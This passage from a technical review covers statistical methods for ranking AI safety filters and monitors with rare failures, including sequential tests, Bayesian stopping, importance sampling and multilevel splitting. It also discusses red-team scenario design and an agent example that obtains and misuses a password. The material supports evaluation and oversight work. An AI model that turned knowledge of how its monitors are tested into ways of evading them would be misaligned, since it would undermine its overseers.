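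Most of the saving comes from passing on budgets, but AnyRank passes on more than Holm's argument allows. It gives each pair one budget, tests both directions at that level, and passes on the whole budget once either direction wins. But a close pair could have been decided in the wrong direction first, and AnyRank reuses the budget that already covered that risk. In a chain of two pairs with tiny differences, if the evaluator continues until both are settled, each pair has nearly a 5% chance of ending in the wrong order, so the total risk is nearly 10%.

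A pair is very unlikely to be ranked in the wrong order when the difference is large, so the excess risk matters only when several pairs are close. Badithela and colleagues checked the error rate on 200 simulated data sets and found it was 4.5%, below the 5% limit. But only one of the ten pairs in that check was close, so the risk could not accumulate across pairs.

The saving depends heavily on this choice. With four policies and a 10% risk, passing on whole budgets lowers the threshold for the last pair from 60 to 10, so that pair needs 44% less evidence. If the reverse claims keep their share, as in Holm's correction, the threshold falls from 120 to 70, and the pair needs only 11% less. An evaluator who needs a strict guarantee should plan for the smaller saving.

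### Why a complete order can mislead

Many leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, in which each competitor has a strength s and A beats B with probability s_A/(s_A + s_B). Fitting the strengths to the observed wins always produces a complete order, however few comparisons there are.

After 1,200 evaluations of the four RoboArena policies, two Bradley–Terry variants ranked PG-Diff above π₀-FAST. AnyRank had not yet ordered the two, and with all the data it ranked π₀-FAST higher. The guarantee covers the procedure and not any single claim, so it doesn't support Badithela and colleagues' inference that the Bradley–Terry order had a 90% chance of being wrong.

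The instability of the rankings is clearer evidence. With seven policies, all four Bradley–Terry variants changed the order of at least two policies between 2,450 and 5,106 evaluations. When the leaderboard's variant ranked fifteen policies, one with only eight comparisons came fourth, ahead of several with more than 700. That policy's score had a very wide error margin, though, so a reader who checked the margin could have seen the problem. AnyRank could not distinguish many of the fifteen policies.

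Bradley–Terry rankings can also be wrong with unlimited data. Badithela and colleagues construct a policy that scores 1 in 70% of trials and 0 in the rest, and a steadier one that always scores 0.8 or 0.9. The steady policy has the higher average, 0.85 against 0.7, but it loses 70% of the head-to-head comparisons, so Bradley–Terry ranks it lower. More data reduces the uncertainty in that ranking without correcting it.

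This error can't occur with independent pass-or-fail rollouts. When only one of methods A and B fails, the probability that it was B is exactly o_B/(o_A + o_B), where o = p/(1 − p) is a method's odds of failure. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the model would rank safety methods correctly given enough failures. With few failures, it would still produce a complete order that the data don't support.

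### Preferences and shared test items

Two other recent methods certify rankings of language models. In SERPANT, from *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), two models answer the same prompt, a person picks the better answer, and a betting process for each pair of models accumulates the evidence. A tournament-like rule determines which models to compare next, and an extension finds the top k models without ordering them all.

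According to Khosravi and Huo, SERPANT applies a Bonferroni correction to all M(M − 1) claims and uses transitivity only to derive further claims from the certified ones. Transitivity has to be assumed for human preferences, since people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but not for failure rates, which are numbers and can't form such a cycle.

Rank confidence sequences are for models that all answer the same test items. The method keeps a list of every possible ordering, including ties, instead of testing pairs separately. Three models have 13 orderings, five have 541 and eight have 545,835. For each ordering, the method averages the wealth of all the bets that should lose if that ordering is true, and deletes the ordering when the average reaches 20. It then reports only what all the remaining orderings agree on.

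The true ordering survives with at least 95% probability, because Ville's inequality also applies to an average of fair or unfavourable bets, however strongly the models' results are correlated.

All three methods aim to limit the family-wise error rate at whatever moment the evaluator looks, but they differ in their data and in the savings reported for them:

| | AnyRank | SERPANT | Rank confidence sequences |
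|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Robot success or progress scores | Human preferences between two answers | Scores of all models on the same items |
| Correction | Budgets passed between pairs | Bonferroni | Elimination of whole orderings |
| Next trial | Favours pairs with large budgets | Tournament | Next item for every remaining model |
| Saving | Up to 50% of trials against Bonferroni | Early stopping of human annotation | Top-3 status of 395 models for 6.2% of one full evaluation |

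Checking results repeatedly can make an ordinary ranking unreliable. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models and checked them 200 times. Rank ranges based on Holm's correction and fixed-size tests contained a false claim in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test, compared with 1.6% for rank confidence sequences.

The 6.2% figure comes from MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 exam questions. The method stops testing a model once the results show whether it belongs in the top three, and most of the 395 models were far below that level. Identifying the top three among only the twenty best models took 31% of a full evaluation. In a simulation with twenty models, it took 22%, while certifying the complete order took 90%. A comparison of five safety methods would have fewer clearly weak candidates to drop early.

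Eliminating whole orderings certifies only slightly more claims than a Bonferroni correction. Khosravi and Huo applied both to the same betting results. In a simulation, their exact elimination method certified about 7% more correct claims than Bonferroni early on and at most 3% more by the end. On real benchmark data, it certified 2% to 5% more for most of the evaluation. For five safety methods, the threshold for the last pair would fall from 400 to about 220, as it would with Holm's correction.

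### From ordinary scores to rare failures

These experiments concern robot performance, preferences between language models and benchmark scores, and none ranks competitors that fail only once in a hundred or two hundred trials. The error guarantees hold however rare failures are, but the number of trials saved depends on the failure rate.

Khosravi and Huo show that evidence, measured as the logarithm of wealth, grows by at most about Δ²/(2ρ) per item, where Δ is the gap between two models' success rates and ρ is the share of items on which exactly one of them succeeds. For the standard pair, Δ is 1.5 points and ρ is 2.5%, which gives 0.0045. Two benchmark models 5 points apart that disagree on 28% of questions give the same figure, so separating them would take about as many trials. Since growth slows as failures get rarer, ranking results from benchmarks carry over only if the budget allows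 for enough failures, not just a similar number of trials.

A graphical procedure also saves no rollouts until the first pair is settled and its budget moves to other pairs. In the five-method example, that takes about 180 rollouts of the 0.5% and 8% methods, but without the 4% and 8% methods it would take well over a thousand. A prior based on gaps in percentage points hardly helps. The widest gap among the five methods is 7.5 points, so even at γ = 10 the easiest pair gets only twice the budget of the hardest. It would be better to base the starting budgets on the predicted number of rollouts each pair needs.

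Badithela and colleagues assume that two robot policies almost never have exactly the same average, and note that the risk for a pair could double if they did. But two safety filters that share most of their code might well fail on exactly the same scenarios and so tie. The evaluator can allow for ties by halving the permitted risk at the start.

Testing monitors on the same stored rollouts is the closest match to the benchmark setting, and shared failures again make the monitors easier to tell apart. In simulations by Khosravi and Huo, strong positive correlation between models reduced the share of a full evaluation needed to settle the top three from 41% to 16%. The evaluator has to name the competing monitors in advance and process the rollouts in an order that doesn't depend on the results. A red team that writes each new scenario to exploit the last failure violates the second requirement.

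## When is another rollout no longer worth its cost?

Some methods have failure rates so close that telling them apart would cost more than any reasonable budget. If method A fails in 0.5% of rollouts and B in 0.6%, a sequential probability ratio test needs an average of about 58,000 rollouts per method, by Wald's formula. With the same settings, it needs only 550 if B fails in 2%. The test takes longer in the first case because B is the method that failed in only 54.6% of the untied pairs, compared with 80% in the second, so each untied pair adds on average 0.0042 to the log of the likelihood ratio instead of 0.193. At $10 per rollout, the evaluator would pay about $1.2 million to detect a difference of one failure per thousand rollouts.

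### The smallest difference that matters

In the 1950s, Robert Bechhofer developed a way to select the best of several populations in which the experimenter sets the smallest difference that matters. Statisticians call the range below it the indifference zone. The test has to find the better method only when the true difference is outside this zone.

The width of the zone should depend on the stakes in deployment. Suppose the chosen method will guard 10,000 tasks and each failure costs $5,000. A difference of 0.1 percentage points in failure rate then amounts to 10 failures, or $50,000. An evaluator who tosses a coin picks the worse method half the time and loses $25,000 on average, so even a perfect test would be worth no more than that.

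| B's failure rate (A's is 0.5%) | Average loss from a coin toss | Average cost of the test at $10 per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $25,000 | $1,160,000 |
| 0.8% | $75,000 | $151,000 |
| 1% | $125,000 | $62,000 |
| 2% | $375,000 | $11,000 |

The two costs are equal when B fails about 0.9% of the time, so the indifference zone is roughly 0.4 percentage points wide. At $466 per rollout, the test would cost about $513,000 even for the standard pair, which is more than choosing by coin toss would cost. The rule that picks a method once it has three fewer failures than the other would still be worth using, at about $186,000.

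A sensible zone also shortens the test when the methods are nearly tied. Suppose the evaluator tests equality against a fourfold difference, and the true rates are 0.5% and 0.6%. By Wald's formula, the test ends after about 1,300 rollouts per method, and about nine times in ten the result is no important difference.

### Giving up on a hopeless test

Stopping for futility means ending a test because it is unlikely to reach a conclusion. The usual measure is conditional power, the probability that the test will succeed given the results so far.

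In the fixed test of 28 untied pairs, we judge B worse if it failed in at least 19. If the score is 7 to 7 halfway through, B has to fail in at least 12 of the remaining 14 pairs. The chance of that is 45% if B fails four times as often as A, but only 0.6% if the methods are equal. The 45% is misleading because it depends on a difference that the first 14 pairs have made doubtful. Averaging over the values of B's share of the failures that remain plausible, starting from a uniform prior, gives a 3% chance.

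A futility rule could stop the test at the halfway point unless B has more failures than A. If the methods are equal, this rule ends 60% of tests there, and when both fail at a rate of 0.5%, each early stop saves about 1,400 rollouts per method. If B is four times as bad, the rule reduces power by only about half a percentage point. The sequential probability ratio test needs no separate futility rule because it stops and accepts equality when it reaches its lower threshold, which would already have happened by the time each method had 7 failures.

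A futility rule slightly lowers the false-positive risk, and some designers use this to justify a lower threshold for success. The evaluator must then follow the futility rule every time, because otherwise the false-positive rate is no longer guaranteed to stay within 5%. Keeping the original threshold slightly reduces power but lets the evaluator continue past the futility rule without losing that guarantee.

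### When one mistake is worse than the other

Setting equal risks for the two errors makes little sense if their consequences are very different. Suppose B is a cheap filter that might replace an expensive safeguard, A. If we wrongly conclude that B is worse, we pay for A unnecessarily, but if we wrongly conclude that they are equal, we deploy a filter that fails four times as often as A.

The evaluator might accept a 10% risk of rejecting B when the methods are equal, but only a 1% risk of the dangerous mistake of clearing B when it is worse. Wald's thresholds then change from 19 and 1/19 to 9.9 and 1/90. The average number of untied pairs, by his formula, falls from 14 to 12 if B is worse and rises from 12 to 17 if the methods are equal, because clearing B now takes stronger evidence.

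When testing has to end, the decision also depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If deploying a bad filter does 20 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the evaluator should deploy the filter only if the probability that it is bad is below 1/21, or 4.8%. Only a Bayesian analysis provides that probability.

### Pricing the next rollouts

A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the results. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) applies this approach to harmful-or-harmless verdicts, focusing on the uncertainty from run-to-run variation in a model's replies.

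For pass-or-fail outcomes the convenient prior is a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b). After k failures in n rollouts it becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and the estimated failure rate is

(a + k) / (a + b + n).

So a and b act like imaginary failures and passes added to the real ones.

Suppose the evaluator gives both methods' failure rates a Beta(1, 49) prior, with a mean of 2%. After 200 rollouts of each, A has failed once and B twice. The estimated failure rates are 0.8% for A and 1.2% for B, and B still has a 31% chance of being the better method.

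More rollouts are worth paying for only if they might change the choice. Let S be the $50 million at stake. The value of a further batch is

S × (lowest estimate now − expected lowest estimate after the batch).

For a single rollout this is zero. If the next rollout of A fails, its estimate rises to 1.195%, still just below B's 1.2%. If the next rollout of B passes, its estimate falls to 1.195%, still far above A's. An evaluator who compared the value of one rollout with its price would stop here, even though larger batches are valuable:

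| Further rollouts of each method | Value of the results | Cost at $10 | Cost at $466 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $20 | $932 |
| 100 | $22,000 | $2,000 | $93,000 |
| 250 | $44,000 | $5,000 | $233,000 |
| 750 | $67,000 | $15,000 | $699,000 |
| Unlimited | $87,000 | – | – |

At $10 per rollout, a batch of about 750 rollouts of each method brings the largest net gain. At $466 per rollout, no batch is worth its cost, so the evaluator should choose A now and accept the 31% chance of being wrong. When failures are rare, one result seldom changes the decision, so the evaluator has to weigh the costs and benefits of whole batches.

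Estimating the value of one batch alone ignores the option to run another after seeing the results. The full calculation is a Bellman recursion, which works backwards from the end of the budget. The value at each point is either the value of stopping now or the expected value after another batch minus that batch's cost, whichever is larger.

*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) uses the Gittins index to choose among configurations of language models. A configuration's index is how good the best alternative would have to be before it made sense to stop testing that configuration. The index is higher for configurations that look promising, are still uncertain or are cheap to run, and the evaluator always tests the one with the highest index. On four ordinary benchmarks, the method often found a nearly best configuration for 1% to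 2% of the cost of running everything, and its stopping rule typically ended testing at 1% to 10% of that cost.

Those savings may not carry over to rare failures. Xie and colleagues treat each batch's average score as approximately normal with a fixed variance, so every batch reduces the uncertainty by the same amount whatever its results. When failures are rare, a batch with two failures leaves much more uncertainty than a batch with none. Their proof that the policy is optimal also requires the recommended configuration to have finished the benchmark. In practice they drop that requirement and recommend the configuration with the highest estimate after subtracting one standard deviation.

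### Cost plus penalty without a prior

Harding and Kandasamy (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Costs in Best Arm Identification*, weigh cost against accuracy without a prior. Earlier bandit methods fix either the budget or the permitted error risk, and an evaluator often has no good reason for a particular number. Harding and Kandasamy instead minimise

expected gap between the best method and the chosen one + c × expected number of rollouts,

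where c is the price of a rollout relative to the penalty. They also study a version that replaces the gap with the probability of choosing wrongly, which penalises every mistake equally, however close the methods are.

They prove that testing stops being worthwhile below a critical gap. For two methods it is about

(σ²c)^(1/3),

where σ measures how much single outcomes vary. A guess costs half the gap on average, and below the critical gap no policy can guarantee a total cost below a quarter of it.

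In the running example, c is $10 divided by $50 million, or 2 × 10⁻⁷. Setting σ to ½, the largest standard deviation a pass-or-fail outcome can have, gives a critical gap of 0.37 percentage points. Using the actual variance at a 0.5% failure rate would lower it to about 0.1 points. The formula gives only the order of magnitude, but the critical gap grows slowly with the price of a rollout, doubling when the price rises eightfold.

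Their algorithm, DBCARE, is a form of successive elimination with a cap on the number of rollouts per method. The cap rises as methods drop out. If several methods are still left at the cap, the evaluator picks the one with the best average. In simulations with two methods, DBCARE did reasonably well across the range of gaps between them, while each conventional algorithm did badly on part of that range. Small fixed budgets failed at moderate gaps, large budgets wasted trials on large gaps, and algorithms with a fixed error risk ran far too long on small gaps.

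The pass-or-fail simulations centred on success rates of 50%, however, and the algorithm uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives very loose bounds when failures are rare. In the running example, the cap is about 10,200 rollouts per method. Even at that cap, DBCARE would drop a method only if the observed rates differed by 5 percentage points, so it would run the standard pair to the cap for about $200,000. The paired sequential test reaches a decision on the same pair for about $12,600. The cap is useful for safety evaluations, but the evaluator should combine it with a test designed for rare failures.

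### Stopping when the estimate is precise

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool released by UK AISI that uses a different criterion. It stops testing when the estimate of a score is precise enough. The tool tracks a credible interval, by default a range that contains the true value with 97% probability according to the Bayesian model. In the main experiment, testing stopped when the interval was less than 5 percentage points wide.

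An evaluation usually repeats each test item several times, and some items are harder than others. Optstop uses a hierarchical model, in which each item has its own success rate and these rates come from a common distribution that the model estimates at the same time. The model can therefore use results from other items to help estimate the success rate of an item with few results. Optstop can stop repeating a single item or a whole group of items. It also stops if the interval is barely shrinking.

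Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of score with low, middling and high performance. He ran all of the roughly 2,000 trials planned for each setting and recorded where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have cut 57% to 97% of the trials, and the average score changed by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Savings were smaller for pass-or-fail scores (59% to 84%) than for continuous ones. These percentages depend on how many trials were originally planned, and UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that evaluations with fewer planned trials may save less.

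A narrow interval doesn't limit the risk of choosing the wrong method. With a uniform prior, 68 clean rollouts make a 97% interval narrower than 5 points, and the 2% method has a 25% chance of producing 68 clean rollouts in a row. The evaluator would then have precise estimates for both methods in the standard pair without knowing which was better. A tighter target is an inefficient remedy, because narrowing the interval to 1 point takes about 3,700 rollouts of the 2% method, three times as many as the fixed-size comparison.

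The interval may also miss the true value more often than its stated level implies. In Pilditch's simulations, 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. He describes the width as a target for precision that does not guarantee accuracy.

Optstop has a safeguard for scores near zero, where a single success may be what the evaluator is looking for. If the estimate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. In a test on synthetic data with a realised success rate of 0.65%, optstop stopped after 120 trials without the safeguard and estimated 2.7%. With the safeguard, it stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%.

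That test switched the safeguard on below 10%, but the default threshold is 1%. An early estimate of 2.7% would not trigger it at the default, and none of the nine main settings did, since the lowest score was about 5%. An evaluator of safety methods would have to score each failure as 1, because otherwise a method that passes 99.5% of the time counts as a high performer and gets no extra caution. The model also restricts every item's rate to between 0.25% and 99.75%, so it can't represent failure rates of 0.05% or 0.2%.

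### Does the stopping rule matter to a Bayesian?

Suppose a method has failed twice in 600 rollouts, and the evaluator wants to know whether its failure rate is below 1%. If the plan was to run 600 rollouts, the p-value is the chance of two or fewer failures at a 1% failure rate, which is 6.1%. If the plan was to stop at the second failure, the p-value is the chance of needing at least 600 rollouts to see two failures at that rate, which is 1.7%. The same results are therefore significant at the 5% level only if the evaluator planned to stop at the second failure.

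A Bayesian who starts with the same prior reaches the same conclusion under either plan, because the likelihood is proportional to p²(1 − p)⁵⁹⁸ in both cases. This is the stopping rule principle, and Pilditch relies on it to justify checking the interval as often as he likes. He notes that it doesn't strictly cover optstop's decisions about single items, because their prior depends on the data.

In 2014 the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder defended the Bayesian position with simulations, which de Heide and Grünwald repeat in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (2017). He generated 20,000 data sets from each of two hypotheses, adding observations to each set until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or the sample reached 25. The final odds were calibrated. For example, among the data sets that ended at about 3.5 to 1, the favoured hypothesis was true about 3.5 times as often as the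 other. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) treats this form of calibration mathematically and notes that it requires a prior that doesn't depend on the stopping rule.

De Heide and Grünwald accept this result but question what it means in practice. Rouder drew the true effects from the same prior he used in the analysis. Researchers often choose a prior because it is standard or convenient, without believing that true effects follow it. When de Heide and Grünwald fixed the true effect at one plausible value, the odds were slightly off with a fixed sample size and much further off with optional stopping. On average, the odds overstated the evidence in data sets where sampling stopped early.

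Some standard priors depend on the stopping rule. Jeffreys' prior is Beta(½, ½) when the number of rollouts is fixed, but it gives more weight to low failure rates when the evaluator stops at a set number of failures. For two failures in 600 rollouts, the estimated failure rate is 0.42% under the first rule and 0.33% under the second.

The two sides agree when the null hypothesis is a single fixed value, such as a 50% chance that either method wins an untied pair. The Bayesian likelihood ratio then equals the wealth from a mixture of bets, so Ville's inequality limits the false-positive risk whatever prior the evaluator chose for the alternative. If the null hypothesis instead puts a prior on an unknown failure rate shared by both methods, that limit generally holds only on average over the prior.

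### A clean record under four priors

The prior matters most when there are no failures. The next table shows what 300 clean rollouts imply under four priors that an evaluator might reasonably choose:

| Prior | Mean before | Estimated rate after | Chance that the rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(½, ½) | 50% | 0.17% | 1.4% |
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 0.33% | 4.9% |
| Beta(1, 49) | 2% | 0.29% | 3.0% |
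| Beta(2, 98) | 2% | 0.50% | 9.1% |

An evaluator who stops once this chance falls below 5% would stop under three of the priors and continue under the fourth. The last two priors have the same mean, but their estimates differ by a factor of three. With no real failures, the estimate is roughly proportional to a, the number of imaginary failures. After 20 failures in 1,000 rollouts, all four priors give an estimate between 2.0% and 2.1%.

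Optstop's default prior is centred on a 50% success rate and gives a typical item about a 1 in 5,000 chance of a rate below 0.5%. Users can change this prior, which suits ordinary benchmarks but is a poor starting point for a method that rarely fails.

The evaluator can check several priors and stop only when all of them support stopping, or simulate the whole procedure at fixed failure rates to see how often it picks the wrong method. The evaluator can also use any prior to decide whether more rollouts are worth their cost, but base the published claim on an anytime-valid test. A bad prior may then waste money or end the evaluation too soon, but the risk of declaring a difference between equal methods stays at or below 5%.

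## What can be done when failures are too rare to observe?

Early stopping and adaptive allocation each saved about half the rollouts in the running example, but the number needed still grows as 1/p as the failure rate p falls. If the standard pair's failure rates were a hundred times lower, even the SPRT would cost about $1.3 million on average at $10 per rollout.

When failures are too rare to observe, the evaluator has to learn more from each rollout. They can run more of the scenarios in which failures are likely, restart rollouts from a point where a failure is already close, or judge most rollouts with a less resource-intensive method. All of these distort the observed failure rate, so the evaluator has to correct for them in a way that preserves the sequential test's guarantee.

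### Running more of the risky scenarios

In stratified sampling, the evaluator sorts scenarios into types (strata) and chooses how many rollouts each type gets. If type j makes up a share qⱼ of the scenario distribution and a method fails in pⱼ of its rollouts, the overall failure rate is

p = Σ qⱼpⱼ.

Suppose the agent has administrator rights in one scenario in ten, and most failures happen there:

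| Scenario type | Share | A fails | B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator rights | 10% | 4.1% | 18.2% |
| Ordinary rights | 90% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| All scenarios | 100% | 0.5% | 2% |

For a fixed number of rollouts, the estimate is most precise when the number given to each type is proportional to qⱼσⱼ, where σⱼ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two methods' outcomes on that type (Neyman's 1934 rule). Here, this rule assigns 47% of the rollouts to the risky tenth of the scenarios.

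Hait gives a version that works with sequential tests. In each round the evaluator draws a type with a chosen probability πⱼ, runs both methods on one scenario of that type, and records

Z = (qⱼ/πⱼ) × (Y_B − Y_A),

where Y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Type j comes up with probability πⱼ, which cancels the πⱼ in the weight, so the average of Z is exactly B's failure rate minus A's. A bettor who multiplies wealth by 1 + λZ is therefore still playing a fair or unfavourable game if B is no worse than A. The evaluator may change the probabilities after every result, as long as they are set before the next scenario is drawn.

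The weights also limit the bets. Wealth can't go below zero, so λ times the largest weight can't exceed 1. The next table shows how this limit affects the example. Its anytime-valid averages assume the best stake for the true rates and ignore overshoot.

| Share of rollouts on risky scenarios | Fixed-size test, 95% power | Anytime-valid test, average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,030 | 580 |
| 25% | 520 | 390 |
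| 47% | 410 | 470 |
| 80% | 700 | 1,160 |

Neyman's split, which puts 80% of trials in risky scenarios, is best for the fixed-size test, but the anytime-valid test does better with 25%. At 80%, ordinary scenarios are so scarce that each carries a weight of 4.5, which limits the stake to 0.22. A failure in a risky scenario has a weight of 0.125, so it changes the bettor's wealth by less than 3%. With this split, the anytime-valid test takes twice as long as it would under the original scenario distribution.

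Hsu and Shekhar derive the same restriction for choosing benchmark questions. They predict how likely a new model is to answer each question from the records of earlier models, and use the predictions to decide which question to ask next. If there are N questions and h is the smallest probability of drawing any of them, the stake against a candidate average m must lie between

−1/[1 − m + 1/(Nh)] and 1/[m + 1/(Nh)].

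With 500 equally likely questions and m at 2%, the largest positive stake is 0.98. If the evaluator makes just one question a tenth as likely to be drawn, the limit falls to 0.10 for every bet, even if that question never comes up.

Hsu and Shekhar tested sampling rules on synthetic benchmarks of 500 questions. With betting intervals, a rule designed to make wealth grow fastest did much worse than drawing questions uniformly, even when given the true probability of a correct answer to each question. With predicted probabilities, no rule was best in all five settings they tried, and uniform sampling remained competitive. Intervals based on likelihood ratios were less sensitive to small sampling probabilities but more sensitive to wrong predictions. The target widths were between 5 and 15 percentage points, far too wide to separate a 0.5% failure rate from 2%. The experiments therefore provide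 little evidence about how the rules would rank for rare failures, but the limit on the stake applies at any failure rate.

An evaluator who also wants a valid interval for each scenario type needs more rollouts. Hait calculates that with J equally common types, combining the separate intervals makes the overall interval at least √J times as wide and multiplies the number of rollouts needed by about J. If only the overall comparison matters, pooling the weighted results is better.

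### Importance sampling

Importance sampling applies the same correction to single scenarios, or even single outputs. The evaluator draws x from a distribution g in which failures are more common than in the real distribution f, and weights each result:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)] × Yᵢ.

A scenario that g produces ten times as often as f counts for one tenth, so the estimate is right on average for any g that can produce every failure that f can. The ideal g would produce only failures, in the same proportions as f. Every weight would then equal p, and one rollout would give the exact answer, but building this g requires already knowing p.

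Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the method to a language model's answers to a fixed prompt. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and weight each by the ratio of its probabilities under the two versions. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, their estimates matched those from plain sampling, and they report estimating rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The evidence is weakest at those low rates, because the plain estimates used 10,000 samples per prompt, which would contain only one harmful answer on average.

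Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested their method on events as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could establish independently. In one family of events with probabilities of 1 in 10 million or less, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training of the altered model. With 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16. That is impressive for events that plain sampling would almost never produce, but too imprecise to distinguish two methods whose failure rates differ fourfold.

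Long outputs make the weights unstable, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If each ratio is 1% too high, the weight of a 1,000-token answer is too high by a factor of about 21,000. Agent rollouts can be far longer. Also, if g rarely produces a certain kind of failure, most estimates are too low, while an occasional one is far too high.

A simple safeguard is to draw a fixed share a of the rollouts from f itself and the rest from g. The weight becomes f/[af + (1 − a)g], which never exceeds 1/a, or 2 when a is one half. Even if g is useless, a bettor who halves the stake accumulates evidence at least half as fast as with plain sampling. Angell and colleagues also mix the two versions of their model, but they do so at every token, which limits each token's ratio but not the product of those ratios.

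### Aiming at one method's failures

To oversample risky scenarios, the evaluator first has to identify them. A program could learn to predict failures from past rollouts, but Yang and colleagues point out that this is a rare-event problem too, since a failure occurs only about once in 1/p rollouts. Collecting 50 failures of the 0.5% method would take about 10,000 rollouts, several times as many as comparing the standard pair. Training the predictor on the worst method available would take fewer rollouts, since the 8% method produces 50 failures in about 625, but the predictor would then learn where that method fails, and the other methods may fail in different scenarios.

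Suppose A fails in half of type X scenarios, which make up 1% of the distribution, and B fails in half of type Y scenarios, which make up 4%. Their failure rates are 0.5% and 2%, as in the standard pair. An evaluator uses a predictor trained on A's failures to choose 500 scenarios, of which 60% are type X and 0.4% are type Y, and runs both methods on them. A fails about 150 times and B about once, so the raw counts make A look far worse.

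Reweighting each failure in X by 1/60 and each failure in Y by 10 gives the right failure rates on average, 0.5% and 2%. But B's estimate then depends on about one failure. In 37% of such evaluations, B doesn't fail at all, so its estimated failure rate is zero and A still looks worse.

A shared mixture avoids most of this problem. The evaluator draws half of the scenarios from the original distribution, a quarter from a distribution aimed at A's failures and a quarter from one aimed at B's, and runs both methods on every scenario. If each aimed distribution hits its target 60% of the time, 500 scenarios produce about 39 failures of A and 43 of B, compared with 2 or 3 of A and 10 of B under plain sampling. No weight exceeds 2, and unanticipated kinds of failure still appear at least half as often as under plain sampling.

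All of this requires known probabilities. A human red-teamer who thinks of a scenario can't say how likely they were to think of it, so there is no weight to apply. Failures found this way show what can go wrong but not how often. The Alignment Research Center suggests asking instead how likely the red team's whole process is to find a failure. That process can be the common scenario distribution for all the methods, provided the team doesn't adapt its scenarios to any one of them.

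### Splitting a failure into stages

Some failures require several steps. An agent might first have to obtain a password and then misuse it. If it obtains the password in 1 of 100 rollouts and misuses it in 1 of 100 of those, it fails in 1 of 10,000. Multilevel splitting estimates each stage separately and multiplies:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K.

The evaluator runs 2,000 rollouts, stopping each one when it ends or reaches the password. About 20 reach it. The evaluator saves the complete state of those 20, restarts each one 100 times, and sees about 20 failures in the 2,000 continuations. If the continuations are independent, these 4,000 partial rollouts estimate the failure rate with a standard error of about a third of the rate. Plain sampling would need 100,000 complete rollouts for the same precision.

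*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) states the technical requirement that the simulator must be able to resume from an intermediate state with fresh, independent randomness. For an agent, that state includes its files, running programs and conversation so far, as well as every service it has changed. An evaluator can save all this in a sealed virtual machine, but can't restore a live website to an earlier state.

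The saved states also have to represent the different ways of reaching the first stage. Suppose the password is useful in only one in ten runs that reach that stage, and the agent misuses it in 10% of those. The overall rate is still 1 in 10,000. But there is a 12% chance that the password is useful in none of the 20 saved states, and then the estimate is zero however many continuations the evaluator runs.

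When a task has no natural stages, a score can measure how close a rollout is to failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes an adaptive version that sets each threshold from the scores observed so far. This version discards the rollouts below the threshold, copies the survivors, varies the copies and repeats. The estimated probability of failure is the product of the shares that survived each round.

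*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to partly written answers. At fixed points, the method sorts the partial answers into groups and copies or drops answers until all groups are about the same size. The members of a group share its total weight, so no probability is lost. The estimate is the combined weight of the answers that end in failure, and the paper proves that this estimate is right on average for any grouping.

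The precision depends on the grouping. For an event with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000, the best grouping was 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by a harm score throughout was only 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling, because early in an answer the score is a poor predictor of how it will end. Random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient. Even with the best grouping, the estimates from 14,336 samples typically varied by more than the probability itself. The 25-fold saving in the password example depends on a clear intermediate stage, which a paragraph of text may not have.

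Splitting has an advantage when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the harm threshold after sampling, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. When they reused samples from Angell and colleagues' method, which were aimed at the original definition, the estimate was 58% too low. Three of the four versions of splitting gave estimates within about 2% of the true rate.

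The evaluator can make splitting anytime-valid by repeating the whole procedure and treating each run as one graded outcome. Each run of Liu and colleagues' procedure gives an unbiased estimate between 0 and 1, so the evaluator can bet on the difference between two safety methods, as N-SCORE does for robot scores. The continuations within a run can't count as separate outcomes because they share ancestors.

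### Starting from prepared states

It is cheaper to construct the intermediate states by hand than to wait for the agent to reach them. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues tested two Gemini 1.0 models this way on a dangerous task with four milestones. Both models failed all ten runs from the start of each milestone. (Completing the task is what a safety evaluator would count as a failure.)

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate an upper limit on the chance of passing four milestones in a row when all 40 milestone runs fail. If each milestone has success probability p, the chance that all 40 runs fail is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which drops to 2.5% at p = 8.8%. The chance of passing all four is then at most 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000, with 97.5% confidence. This limit is no higher if the milestones have different success probabilities. Without milestones,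 establishing the same limit would take about 61,000 complete rollouts with no success.

The number of attempts an agent can make at an acceptable risk depends on what it loses when one fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues count each try at a single milestone as one attempt. With the same record, the total risk stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

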